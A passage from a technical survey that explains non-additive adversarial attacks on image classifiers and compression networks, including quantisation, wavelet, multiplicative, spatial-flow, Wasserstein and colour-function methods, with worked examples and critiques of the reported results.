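The high-frequency constraint may make the attack weaker against defences that smooth or compress an image. The constraint alone doesn't make the attack non-additive, since any change confined to d still adds a fixed pattern of noise to the pixels.

### Removing information with AdvDrop

JPEG compresses a picture by rounding its DCT coefficients. A quantisation table gives a rounding interval q for each frequency. The encoder divides each coefficient by its q and rounds the result to a whole number, and the decoder multiplies that number by q. A larger interval leaves fewer possible values. The accompanying table shows the effect on coefficients of 37 and 60.

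| Interval q | 37 becomes | 60 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 60 |
| 10 | 40 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 0 | 80 |

Rounding at an interval of 50 makes the two coefficients equal. It can also strengthen a coefficient, as it does here by raising 37 to 50.

Duan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *AdvDrop*, turned this process into an attack by optimising the quantisation table. The image changes as follows:

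1. Split the image into blocks of eight by eight pixels and shift the pixel values so that they are centred on zero.
2. Apply the DCT to each block.
3. Round the coefficients with the current table.
4. Invert the DCT and compute the classifier's loss.
5. Use the sign of the loss gradient to change the table entries by whole units, within the budget.

Every entry starts at 1, an interval that rounds each coefficient to the nearest whole number and leaves the picture almost unchanged. The budget limits how far any entry may move from 1. The attack is non-additive because the attacker chooses and limits rounding intervals, whose effect depends on the picture. For example, an interval of 50 rounds both 37 and 60 to 50, which adds 13 to the first coefficient and subtracts 10 from the second.

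Rounding has no useful gradient, so AdvDrop replaces each jump with a smooth tanh curve and makes the curve steeper as the attack runs. To see how this works, let f be the fraction left over after dividing by q, and round it with

½(1 + tanh(k(f − ½))).

For a coefficient of 37 and an interval of 50, f is 0.74. The smooth version gives about 36 with k = 2, close to the original value, and 49.6 with k = 10, close to the 50 that true rounding gives. BPDA instead uses true rounding in every forward pass.

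Duan and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-50, a convolutional network, using 2,000 ImageNet pictures that it had classified correctly.

| Limit on the change to the table | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98.55% | 97.20% |
| 60 | 99.85% | 99.45% |
| 100 | 100.00% | 99.95% |

Removing detail was enough even to make the network output a label chosen in advance, though these targeted attacks needed more steps. It also made the image files smaller, by an average of 36% with a limit of 100, whereas noise from projected gradient descent made them larger.

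Duan and colleagues also report that AdvDrop's images were closer to the originals in LPIPS than those from projected gradient descent. But they plotted LPIPS against the change in file size, which doesn't measure how strongly an attack affects the classifier. The comparison is evidence that quantisation can remove a lot of data without much visible change, but it doesn't show that AdvDrop's changes are less visible than those of projected gradient descent at equal attack strength.

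Unlike noise of unlimited size, AdvDrop can't produce every possible image. If the intervals keep growing, every coefficient eventually rounds to zero and the image becomes blank. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks* (2022) argues that AdvDrop can also hardly increase the network's confidence in the wrong label, because the attacked image contains so little information. This is compatible with the high success rates, since they measure only whether the label changed.

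### A logarithm that protects large coefficients

Kalmykov and colleagues change a wavelet coefficient w with the map

sign(w) · log(exp|w| + n),

where n is the noise the attacker chooses. With n = 0, the map returns w. With small positive n, it moves w away from zero by about n·exp(−|w|), so large coefficients move less. This is the effect of n = 0.05:

| Coefficient w | Change |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
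| 0.01 | 0.048 |
| 0.1 | 0.044 |
| 1 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.0025 |

Large coefficients usually come from strong edges and outlines, where a change is easy to notice. Small ones come from faint texture, which can hide noise.

A coefficient of zero never changes, because sign(0) is 0 and the map multiplies by it. The smallest nonzero coefficients move the most, so the map jumps at zero. If all four pixels in a two-by-two block have the same value, their three differences are zero, and the attack can't create detail inside that block. It can still make the whole block lighter or darker by changing coefficients at coarser scales. A negative n can change the sign of a small coefficient. With n = −0.05, for instance, 0.01 becomes −0.041.

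The protection for large coefficients is also weaker at fine scales than it may appear from the table. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the detail coefficients at the finest scale can't exceed 1 in size, so the map leaves at least about exp(−1), or 37%, of the noise there, even on the sharpest possible edge. After three rounds of the transform, the approximation coefficients range from 0 to 8. A uniform mid-grey area has a coefficient of 4 and receives less than 2% of the noise. The map therefore protects the broad pattern of brightness much more than fine edges.

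The attack also limits n separately at each scale. With the paper's settings, the limit is about 0.097 for the finest details, 0.054 for the middle scale, 0.03 for the coarsest details and 0.017 for the approximation.

For a single image, this is equivalent to adding noise to the coefficients, with a separate limit for each one. The map is still non-additive under the definition used so far, because the attacker limits n, and the same n changes the pixels of different images differently.

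### What the T-MLA comparison measured

T-MLA targets neural image compression, not classification. A compression network encodes a picture as a small file and decodes the file into an approximate copy. The attacker alters the picture slightly so that the decoded copy is badly distorted. The results measure this distortion, so they don't show how well the map would work on a classifier.

Kalmykov and colleagues measured both kinds of change with peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1, PSNR is −10·log₁₀ of the mean squared error, so a higher value means a smaller difference. The input PSNR compares the attacked picture with the clean one, and the output PSNR does the same for the decoded copy. An attacker wants a high input PSNR and a low output PSNR.

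The table compares T-MLA with projected gradient descent on pixels and with the log-exponential map applied directly to pixels. It gives averages over three image sets, with input PSNR followed by output PSNR.

| Attack | Cheng2020-Anchor | Cheng2020-Attention | LIC-TCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive noise on pixels | 40.2 / 8.9 | 30.7 / 6.4 | 34.4 / 11.0 |
| Log-exponential map on pixels | 43.4 / 21.3 | 37.0 / 32.1 | 36.7 / 14.7 |
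| Log-exponential map on wavelets | 55.8 / 25.0 | 49.1 / 25.2 | 54.3 / 25.7 |

T-MLA changed the input far less than additive noise did, but it also damaged the output far less. T-MLA's loss targets an output PSNR of 25 and an input PSNR of 50 or 55, while the additive attack had no such targets. The table therefore doesn't show how visible the additive noise would be if it caused only as much damage as T-MLA.

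On Cheng2020-Attention, the wavelet version of the log-exponential attack changed the input less and damaged the output more than the other log-exponential attack, so working at several scales clearly helped. It is harder to judge how much the logarithm contributed, because none of the three attacks adds plain noise to wavelet coefficients with the same loss.

In a test on Cheng2020-Anchor, the damage from APGD and T-MLA was closer to equal. APGD, adapted to the compression task, produced an output PSNR of 25.2 with an input PSNR of 42.1, well below T-MLA's input PSNR of 55.8. This supports the claim that T-MLA can be much less visible than pixel noise, although APGD works within a fixed budget and doesn't try to make the noise smaller.

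The type of wavelet had little effect. Across five families, input PSNR varied only between 53.9 and 55.1, and output PSNR between 24.7 and 25.3. The number of scales had more effect on where the noise appeared. With one scale, the noise spread into flat areas such as walls, while two or three scales concentrated it in textured areas.

An input PSNR of 55.8 corresponds to a typical change of 0.4 brightness levels out of 255. Saving a picture with 256 levels rounds each value to a whole level, which adds an error of about 0.3 levels. This rounding error is almost as large as the perturbation and could weaken the attack unless the attacker allows for it.

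Smoother pictures tended to lose more quality. On a set of 24 photographs, the correlation between local complexity and loss of quality was −0.63 for Cheng2020-Anchor and −0.68 for LIC-TCM. On two larger sets it was only −0.24, even though Kalmykov and colleagues had excluded pictures with both low complexity and little damage from those sets as outliers. Such pictures would count against the trend. Some might have been damaged little because many of their detail coefficients were zero.

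### Multiplying pixels

Multiplying a pixel by a factor m is the same as adding log m to its logarithm:

log(x · m) = log x + log m.

*MultAV* (Lo and Patel, 2021) uses multiplication to attack networks that recognise actions in videos. At each iteration, the attack multiplies a pixel by a factor slightly above 1 if the gradient is positive and divides by it if the gradient is negative. It also limits the ratio between the new and original values. A limit of 1.04 means that the logarithm of each pixel can change by at most log 1.04, about 0.039. The attack is therefore projected gradient descent with an L∞ budget on the logarithm of the image.

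The logarithm doesn't change which way each pixel should move. The gradient with respect to log x is x·g, which has the same sign as g because x is positive. The pixel's brightness affects only the size of the change. For the three-pixel image (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) with gradient (3, −1, 0.5), changing each pixel by the full ratio of 1.04 gives about (0.208, 0.481, 0.936). The bright third pixel changes more than four times as much as the dark first one, even though the first pixel's gradient is six times as large.

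The equivalence is less exact for the L2 version of the attack. The steepest L2 step on the logarithm follows x·g, but Lo and Patel use the pixel gradient g in the exponent, so their step gives relatively more weight to dark pixels than the steepest step would.

The attacks were tested on UCF101, a set of 13,320 videos showing 101 kinds of action. A network trained on clean videos had 76.9% accuracy without an attack. Networks were also trained on multiplicative attacks and on matching additive ones. The table shows accuracy under the multiplicative attacks, three of which change only part of the picture.

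| Multiplicative attack | Trained on clean videos | Trained on additive version | Trained on multiplicative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pixels, L∞ | 7.19% | 41.61% | 47.00% |
| All pixels, L2 | 2.67% | 9.94% | 16.23% |
| A rectangle | 2.30% | 42.45% | 44.12% |
| A frame around the border | 0.26% | 51.23% | 66.35% |
| 100 scattered pixels per video frame | 4.02% | 54.74% | 55.54% |

Training on additive noise raised accuracy against the multiplicative L∞ attack by 34 percentage points, compared with 40 for training on that attack itself. The gap between the two kinds of training was largest for the border attack and almost absent for scattered pixels. Lo and Patel explain that isolated pixels look much the same whether an attacker adds to them or multiplies them.

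Part of the L∞ gap may come from the size of the changes rather than from multiplication. The additive training used a budget of 4/255, or about 0.016. A ratio of 1.04 allows a larger change than this for any pixel brighter than about 0.39, and a pixel of 0.9 can change by 0.036, more than twice the budget. Lo and Patel chose the settings to make the attacks similarly strong, but they didn't test the multiplicatively trained networks against additive noise, so the gap could simply reflect the usual advantage of training on the attack used in the test.

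## Moving pixels instead of changing their values

An attacker can also change an image by keeping its pixel values and shifting their positions. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues developed one such attack, stAdv, in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018). It optimises a flow field, which holds a horizontal and a vertical displacement for each pixel, and penalises differences in displacement between neighbouring pixels instead of large changes in pixel values.

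### Reading each pixel from a new position

The pixel at column u and row v of the new image takes its value from the old image at (u + Δu, v + Δv). This position usually falls between pixels, so stAdv uses bilinear interpolation, which averages the four surrounding pixels. The weight of each pixel is

(1 − horizontal distance) · (1 − vertical distance).

Suppose the position is a quarter of a pixel to the right of the top-left pixel and half a pixel below it. The weights are then 0.375 for each left pixel and 0.125 for each right pixel. If the top pixels are 0.2 and 0.6 and the bottom pixels are 0.4 and 0.8, the new value is 0.4. An average can't lie outside the range of the values it averages, so the result is always a valid pixel value.

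The attack repeats these steps:

1. Build the new image from the current flow field.
2. Run the classifier and compute the margin by which the target label trails, as in the Carlini and Wagner attack.
3. Add a penalty for uneven displacement.
4. Compute the gradient for every displacement with the chain rule.
5. Update the flow field with L-BFGS.

### Edges change and flat areas don't

The row of pixels (0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9) has a sharp edge in the middle. If the second pixel is sampled a quarter of a pixel to the right, linear interpolation gives it the value 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3. The edge has moved by only a quarter of a pixel, but the value has changed by 0.2, or 51/255, which is more than six times a usual noise budget of 8/255.

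The same displacement leaves the first pixel at 0.1, because its right-hand neighbour has the same value. In a completely flat area, no displacement within the area changes any pixel values, however sensitive the network is to those pixels, whereas additive noise can still change them.

The gradient with respect to displacement also depends on the difference between neighbouring pixels, because the interpolated value changes at a rate equal to that difference. At the edge, the difference is 0.8. If the loss gradient for the second pixel's value is 3, moving its reading position to the right raises the loss at a rate of 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 per pixel of displacement. In the flat area, the rate is zero.

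Interpolation also has a kink at every whole-pixel position. For the second pixel, the slope is 0.8 to the right and zero to the left. A flow field of zeros puts every pixel on such a kink, so the software has to use one of the slopes.

### A penalty for uneven displacement

stAdv minimises the margin loss plus λ·L_flow, with λ set to 0.05 in the main experiments. The penalty is

L_flow = Σ √((Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)²),

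where the sum runs over every pixel p and each of its neighbours q. Displacing one pixel by a quarter of a pixel while its four neighbours stay in place costs 2, because the sum counts each of the four pairs twice. Shifting the whole picture by three pixels costs nothing.

The penalty is lower for fields in which large areas move together, but it doesn't rule out abrupt jumps. Along a row, a single jump of one pixel adds as much to the penalty as ten steps of 0.1 pixels, because the formula adds the lengths of the differences without squaring them.

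Xiao and colleagues tested the attack on undefended networks with target labels chosen in advance. It succeeded on at least 99.95% of images against three handwritten-digit networks, and on 99.56% and 98.84% against two CIFAR-10 networks. People found the displaced pictures hard to tell from the originals. The success rates aren't directly comparable with those of fixed-budget attacks, because the penalty discourages distortion but doesn't cap it.

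The displacements were largest near edges, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign that edges matter to the network. But displacement has no effect in flat areas, so it would be largest near edges whatever the network relied on. Their mountain bike example is more informative. The attack made a network label the photograph "goldfish", "Maltese dog" or "tabby cat", and each time nearly 90% of the displacement fell on the bike, although the photograph contained other objects.

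Later attacks use the same interpolation but restrict what moves. *SSTA* (2023) applies the flow field only within a mask over the salient part of the picture. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) shifts only the colour information. *STBA* (2024) displaces only the high-frequency part of the picture. It estimates the gradient by querying the model, so the attacker doesn't need the weights.

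### Finding a small displacement with ADef

*ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) adapts DeepFool to flow fields. Each step uses DeepFool's formula with displacements in place of pixel changes. The gradient with respect to a displacement is the pixel gradient multiplied by the local slope of the image, so the step is small where the image is nearly flat.

The three-weight classifier gives the image (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) a score of 0.2. Suppose only the middle pixel can move. Its value rises by 0.4 per pixel of displacement to the right, and its weight is −1.0, so the score falls by 0.4 per pixel. A displacement of 0.2/0.4, or half a pixel, therefore raises the middle value to 0.7 and lowers the score to zero. Extending the displacement by 10%, as ADef does on ImageNet when it lands on the boundary, lowers the score to −0.02 and changes the label.

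To attack a network, ADef smooths each deformation step with a Gaussian blur, applies it to the image and repeats until the label changes. It measures the resulting deformation by the largest displacement of any pixel and counts an attack as successful only if this is at most three pixels. The next table gives the success rate on undefended networks, with averages over the successful attacks.

| Network | Success rate | Largest displacement, in pixels | L∞ change |
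|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, network A | 99.85% | 1.20 | 0.75 |
| MNIST, network B | 99.51% | 1.08 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 98.94% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 99.78% | 0.56 | 0.19 |

On ImageNet, moving pixels by little more than half a pixel changed some of their values by about 50/255. The attack needed four or five rounds on average.

Smoother flow fields weakened the attack. On Inception v3, its success rate fell from 99.12% without smoothing to 67.54% with the widest blur tested, and the average largest displacement roughly doubled. Alaifari and colleagues point out that the three-pixel limit may be too strict for smooth fields, since a large area can move several pixels without looking distorted.

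The largest displacement is also an imperfect measure because different flow fields can produce the same image. In a flat area, for example, pixels can move two or three positions without any visible effect.

The results for digits are harder to interpret because a small change of shape can turn one digit into another. One handwritten 9 had to have its pixels moved by up to 0.57 pixel widths before the network classified it as a 4, and by up to 2.53 before the network classified it as a 1. Some of the deformed digits had started to look like their new label, so the network's answer for these is less clearly wrong. For example, the top of one 4 had curved toward the shape of a 9.

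### Rotating and shifting the whole picture

A rotation or a shift is also a flow field, but a few numbers determine all of its displacements. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let the attacker choose one angle, up to 30° in either direction, and two shifts, each up to roughly 10% of the picture's size (3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 24 on ImageNet).

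They compared three ways to search this range:

- Grid search tried 31 angles and five values for each shift, or 775 combinations in all.
- Random search tried ten combinations and kept the worst one for the model.
- The gradient attack started from a random combination and took 200 steps.

The figures below are the accuracy of ordinary networks, in per cent.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
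|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random combination | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Gradient steps | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of ten random combinations | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid search | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps did about as well as a single random combination of angle and shift. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift, they found many low peaks on these image sets and large flat regions on MNIST.

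Suppose the loss has a low peak at 4° and a high one at 20°. Gradient steps that start at 0° climb to 4° and stop. The grid search tries an angle every 2°, so it tests 20° and finds the higher peak.

Mądry and colleagues had found that local maxima of the loss have similar values for pixel noise. The maxima differ much more for rotations and shifts, and with only three numbers to adjust, there are few ways to get past a low one.

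The comparison is slightly unfair to the gradient attack, which had one random start while random search had ten tries. If the gradient attack had used the same ten starting points and kept the best image it evaluated, it could not have done worse than random search, though it could still have done much worse than grid search.

Rotating images lowered accuracy more than shifting them, and combining the two lowered it most. On CIFAR-10, grid search reduced accuracy to 66.2% with shifts alone, 24.7% with rotations alone and 2.8% with both.

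Rotating or shifting an image can also cut off part of it, which might explain some of the errors. To test this, the researchers trained new networks on images with a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view. Grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet, so the missing parts were not the main cause of the errors.

### Limiting the cost of moving brightness

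*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) describes an attack that moves brightness between pixels. It scales the image so that its pixel values add up to 1. Each movement is measured as the amount of brightness moved multiplied by the distance it travels, and the Wasserstein distance between two images is the smallest total movement that turns one into the other. If this distance is limited to 0.1, the attacker can move 10% of the brightness by one pixel, or 5% by two.

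In the row (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), moving 0.1 from the first pixel to the second gives (0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1). The amount moved times the distance in pixels is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Moving the same amount to the fourth pixel instead gives (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2), and the product is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The two changes are the same size in L∞, L2, L1 and L0, because these norms don't depend on where the changed pixels are.

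Unlike a flow field, which copies existing values, this attack can change a flat area. If two neighbouring pixels are both 0.5, moving 0.1 from one to the other makes them 0.4 and 0.6 and leaves their total unchanged.

The attack is on the border between additive and non-additive. It takes ordinary gradient steps on the pixels, then projects the result onto the images within the Wasserstein budget. When the cost is the ordinary distance between pixels, as in the main experiments, the Wasserstein distance depends only on the difference δ between the images, by Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. The distance is then another norm for noise whose entries add up to zero, so the attack is additive.

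In practice, the scaling makes the budget larger for brighter pictures. The attack can move brightness only within a block of five by five pixels around its starting point, which makes the cost depend partly on the picture.

*Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020) instead optimises the transport plan, which lists how much brightness goes from each pixel to every other. This makes the attack non-additive. Suppose the loss gradient for three pixels in a row is (3, −1, 0.5). Moving 0.01 from the second pixel to the first raises the loss by 0.01 × (3 + 1) = 0.04, for a Wasserstein distance of 0.01. Moving 0.01 from the third pixel to the first raises the loss by only 0.025, for twice the Wasserstein distance.

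Projection is the hard part because a full transport plan has an entry for every pair of pixels. Wong and colleagues restricted movement to small blocks and used a much faster approximate projection. With a budget of 0.1, their attack reduced the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 network from 94.7% to 3%.

The approximation made the attack much weaker than it could have been. In one test, Wu and colleagues projected a point onto a budget of 0.5, which should have put it at a distance of exactly 0.5. The approximate method put it between 0.27 and 0.44, depending on its settings, which left part of the budget unused.

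With a budget of 0.005 on CIFAR-10, the earlier attack left accuracy at 65.6%, even after Wu and colleagues had tuned it. Their own attack, which uses an exact projection, reduced accuracy to 3.4%. On the first 100 ImageNet validation images, accuracy was 38.1% under the earlier attack and 7% under theirs.

Wu and colleagues also found that the earlier software clipped pixel values above 1. Clipping is harmless for ordinary noise, but here it removes brightness from the image, so the two images no longer have the same total brightness and the Wasserstein distance between them is undefined. They fix this with a final projection that satisfies both the budget and the pixel limits. This weakens the attack, raising accuracy in the CIFAR-10 test from 0.2% to 3.4%.

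The two papers also disagree about why the perturbations follow the shapes in the picture. Wong and colleagues noticed this pattern in their perturbations and considered it a property of the Wasserstein distance. Wu and colleagues attribute it to the approximation, which spreads the movement over many pixels. Their more exact attacks usually moved only a few pixels, and they could reproduce the shapes by making the approximation cruder.

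### One flow field and one noise pattern for all images

Zhang and colleagues call their combination of displacement and noise GUAP. It learns a single flow field and a single noise pattern and applies both to every image:

x' = F(x) + δ,

where F moves the pixels and δ is the noise.

A small generator network turns a random pattern into the flow field and the noise. The attack scales both to their limits, applies them to a batch of training images and clips the results to valid pixel values. It then adjusts the generator to increase the classifier's loss, which requires the classifier's gradients.

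The generator is trained on log(1 + cross-entropy) instead of plain cross-entropy. If the cross-entropy for one image rises from 1 to 99, the plain loss rises by 98 but the logarithmic loss rises by only 3.9. A few badly misclassified images therefore can't dominate the average, and training puts more weight on changing the labels of the others.

The noise has an L∞ budget of ε, and the flow field has a separate limit, τ. For each of four directions, the attack calculates the root-mean-square difference between each pixel's displacement and that of its neighbour in that direction. The largest of the four results may not exceed τ. The table compares this measure with those of stAdv and ADef for a 32 by 32 pixel image.

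| Displacement | stAdv penalty | ADef, largest displacement | GUAP measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture shifted by 3 pixels | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| One pixel displaced by 2 pixels | 16 | 2 | 0.09 |
| Whole picture rotated by 5° | about 346 | 1.9 | 0.09 |

Zhang and colleagues use τ = 0.1, which would allow all three changes. They chose this value because larger ones visibly bent straight lines in some pictures. τ limits only the average difference between neighbouring displacements, so it doesn't cap the difference for every pair of neighbours. They incorrectly describe it as a limit on how far each pixel can move.

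The table below shows the percentage of test images on which each attack succeeded. The first column of results is for the universal noise of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

| Image set and network | Earlier noise, ε = 0.04 | GUAP noise only, ε = 0.04 | Flow and noise, ε = 0.03 | Flow and noise, ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 57.2 | 84.25 | 86.86 | 89.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet101 | 76.0 | 88.58 | 89.45 | 89.56 |
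| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 67.9 | 89.23 | 90.09 | 90.09 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 78.3 | 97.06 | 98.25 | 98.47 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 77.8 | 94.80 | 97.00 | 99.24 |
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 84.0 | 95.15 | 96.74 | 99.03 |
| ImageNet, GoogLeNet | 78.9 | 90.60 | 94.42 | 97.82 |

The paper's abstract gives a best result of 90.9% for CIFAR-10, but the highest figure in its results is 90.09%. There may be little room for improvement on CIFAR-10 because it has ten classes of equal size, so a pattern that made the network give every image the same label would change only about 90% of the labels.

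With the noise budget ε fixed at 0.04, adding the flow field raised the success rate by 1 to 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 1 to 7 on ImageNet. On all seven networks, the flow field combined with noise of 0.03 succeeded more often than noise of 0.04 alone.

Displacing pixels accounted for more of the improvement over earlier attacks on some networks than on others. On the CIFAR-10 version of VGG19, the best earlier attack in the comparison succeeded on 66.6% of images. GUAP's noise alone raised this to 84.25%, and the flow field added another 5 points. On GoogLeNet, the best earlier attack already succeeded on 90.37% of images, and nearly all of the gain came from the flow field.

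Displacement also reduced the number of training images the attack needed. On GoogLeNet, the combined attack with ε = 0.03 reached a success rate of about 80% with 1,000 images, while noise alone needed 4,000.

The evidence on transfer is less clear. The combined perturbation transferred between GoogLeNet and the other three ImageNet networks on 82% to 94% of images in one direction and 32% to 58% in the other. The paper's text and the caption of its results table contradict each other about which direction had the higher rates. Zhang and colleagues conclude that displacement improves transfer, but give no matching figures for noise alone.

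## Changing colour or sharpness with a single function

An attacker can also leave every pixel in place and change its colour, using one function f for the whole picture. Laidlaw and Feizi call this a functional attack:

(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) → (f(x₁), f(x₂), …, f(xₙ)).

In a colour picture, each xᵢ is the colour of one pixel, so f takes three numbers and returns three. The attacker optimises f and limits how much it can change each colour. Blur and fog also apply one function to the whole picture, but each pixel's new value depends on its neighbours as well as its own colour.

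### Equal colours stay equal

If a function f changes the grey value 0.2 to 0.25 and 0.6 to 0.58, it changes the row of pixels (0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0.6) by (0.05, −0.02, 0.05, −0.02). The same function changes the row (0.6, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2) by (−0.02, −0.02, 0.05, 0.05). The difference varies with the image because f depends only on a pixel's colour, not on its position. A wall of one colour therefore stays uniform, though its colour may change.

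As with a change of brightness, this makes the attack weaker than noise of the same size, because opposing gradients cancel. By the chain rule, the gradient for f at a given colour is the sum of the gradients at all pixels of that colour, so gradients of 3 and −1 at the two pixels with value 0.2 add up to only 2.

In return, the attacker can make larger changes before a person notices. When working with red, green and blue values, Laidlaw and Feizi let each one change by up to 0.1, or about 25/255, which is three times the usual noise budget of 8/255. They found the results almost indistinguishable from the originals.

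### How ReColorAdv works

The ReColorAdv attack stores the function f as a grid of colours, each paired with the new colour it maps to. The preferred version has a grid with 16 levels of brightness and 32 levels on each of two colour axes, or 16,384 colours in all. At the identity parameter, every grid colour maps to itself.

Most pixels have colours that fall between grid points. ReColorAdv gives such a pixel a weighted average of the new colours at the eight surrounding points, which is bilinear interpolation extended to three dimensions. On a single grey axis, the average uses only two points. If f changes the neighbouring grid points 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.45 and 0.58, a pixel of 0.5 becomes 0.515 and a pixel of 0.45 becomes 0.4825.

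Each round of the attack goes as follows:

1. Compute the new picture from the current grid.
2. Run the classifier and compute the margin by which the correct label leads.
3. Add 0.05 times a penalty for uneven colour changes.
4. Update the grid colours with a gradient step.
5. Clip each grid colour's change to the limit on each axis.

After 300 rounds, the attack returns the picture with the lowest loss. The penalty is

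Σ ‖(f(g_j) − g_j) − (f(g_k) − g_k)‖₂,

where the sum runs over every grid colour g_j and each of its neighbours g_k. This is the stAdv penalty on flow fields, except that the neighbours are similar colours instead of nearby pixels. If the attack lightens one shade of green, the penalty discourages it from darkening the next shade.

The penalty matters more than the rule that equal colours stay equal. The grid holds 49,152 numbers, 16 times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture. Such a picture has only 1,024 pixels, and in a photograph many of them differ slightly in colour, so without the penalty and the interpolation, f could treat many pixels almost independently. Laidlaw and Feizi saw something similar when they used a finer brightness scale. The attack sometimes turned the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple, so they reduced the number of brightness levels.

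### Why CIELUV works better than RGB

Distance in RGB poorly matches how different two colours look, and RGB doesn't separate brightness from hue. CIELUV is a colour space with one axis for brightness, L, and two for colour, U and V. It is designed so that the straight-line distance between two colours roughly matches the difference a person sees. The same limit on distance therefore allows similar visible changes everywhere in the space. In one example from Laidlaw and Feizi, the RGB attack left bright green patches on a picture and the CIELUV attack did not.

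ReColorAdv was also stronger in CIELUV than in RGB. It reduced the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 network from 92.2% to 3.0% with CIELUV and to 5.9% with RGB. Noise with a budget of 8/255 reduced accuracy to zero.

| Colour space | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| RGB | 8.2% |
| RGB, each channel changed separately | 9.3% |
| CIELUV | 4.4% |
| CIELUV, each channel changed separately | 8.4% |
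| YPbPr, designed for video signals | 2.6% |
| HSV (hue, saturation and value), approximated | 2.1% |

The last two spaces gave the strongest attacks, so the reason to use CIELUV is how the pictures look. HSV is also hard to optimise in because its conversion from RGB has jumps in slope, so Laidlaw and Feizi had to approximate the conversion.

The paper's limits for CIELUV are unclear. It scales each axis to run from 0 to 1 and allows a change of 0.06 on each. It says this means 6 units of L but only 3 of U and V, since changes of hue are easier to notice. By its own scaling formula, however, 0.06 is 12 units of U and V, which would make the colour limits looser than the brightness limit.

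### What scaling and noise can reach together

The earlier example of brightness combined with noise illustrates a theorem that Laidlaw and Feizi prove by constructing an image that requires both changes. The limits are again 10% for scaling and 0.03 for noise. Scaling two grey pixels, (0.8, 0.6), by 0.9 gives (0.72, 0.54), and then adding 0.03 to the first gives (0.75, 0.54).

Noise alone can't change the second pixel by 0.06, and scaling alone would need different factors for the two pixels, 0.9375 for the first and 0.9 for the second.

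For the general proof, let s be the largest proportional change and ε the noise budget, with s larger than ε. The constructed image is

((1 − s)x₁ + ε, (1 − s)x₂),

and any further pixels are also scaled by 1 − s. The second pixel moves by s·x₂, which is more than ε whenever x₂ is above ε/s, so noise alone fails. To match the second pixel, scaling alone must use the factor 1 − s, and the first pixel then falls short by ε.

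The paper states the theorem for a set of clean images, but this argument covers only one image at a time. If the set also contained (0.75, 0.54), the attacker could reach that image by leaving it unchanged. The theorem also does not show whether the extra images fool a classifier. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, noise alone reduced accuracy to zero, so the combination could not lower it further.

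### Shifting hue and saturation

*Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) uses a much simpler colour function with only two adjustable numbers. It first converts the picture to HSV, where hue is the position on the colour wheel, saturation is the strength of the colour, and value is the largest of the red, green and blue numbers. It then adds one number to the hue of every pixel and another to the saturation, and leaves the value unchanged.

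A hue shift can change a pixel by far more than any usual noise budget. Moving the hue of an orange pixel, (0.8, 0.4, 0.2), a third of the way round the wheel gives (0.2, 0.8, 0.4), a green with the same value of 0.8. This lowers the red channel by 0.6. The same shift leaves a grey pixel of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) unchanged, because grey has no hue.

The attack finds the hue and saturation shifts by random search, without gradients. It tries up to 1,000 combinations. The hue shift can take any value from the start, while the range of saturation shifts begins at zero and widens with each trial. This favours small saturation changes, since large ones leave the picture grey or garish.

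On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced the VGG16 network's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%. The first trial, which changes only the hue, fooled the network on more than 14% of the images. When target labels were chosen in advance, the attack succeeded 35.4% of the time, a high rate for a search over two numbers.

Hosseini and Poovendran rely on people naming objects by shape more than by colour. Their attack therefore keeps the object recognisable but doesn't keep the colours natural. Laidlaw and Feizi, who count it as a special case of their functional attack, point to the green skies and purple fields it produces. Preserving the value doesn't fully preserve brightness either. Pure yellow and pure blue both have a value of 1, although yellow looks much lighter.

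Researchers still use the attack as a baseline. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing unrestricted adversarial examples on people, describes it as the first colour-based unrestricted attack. To test it, the researchers generated hue-shifted images to attack ResNet-50 and recruited viewers online after screening them for colour blindness.

### Colour curves and recolouring networks

Photo-editing software often adjusts colour with a curve for each channel, and an attacker can optimise such curves. *Natural Color Fool* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack called ACE that uses curves made of straight pieces. For example, a curve that maps 0 to 0, 0.5 to 0.6 and 1 to 1 turns 0.25 into 0.3 and 0.75 into 0.8.

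The result resembles an ordinary photo filter, but separate curves can't change red differently depending on how much blue a pixel contains. In the test of colour spaces, the network kept 8.4% accuracy instead of 4.4% when Laidlaw and Feizi changed each CIELUV channel separately, which gives a rough idea of how much this limit weakens the attack.

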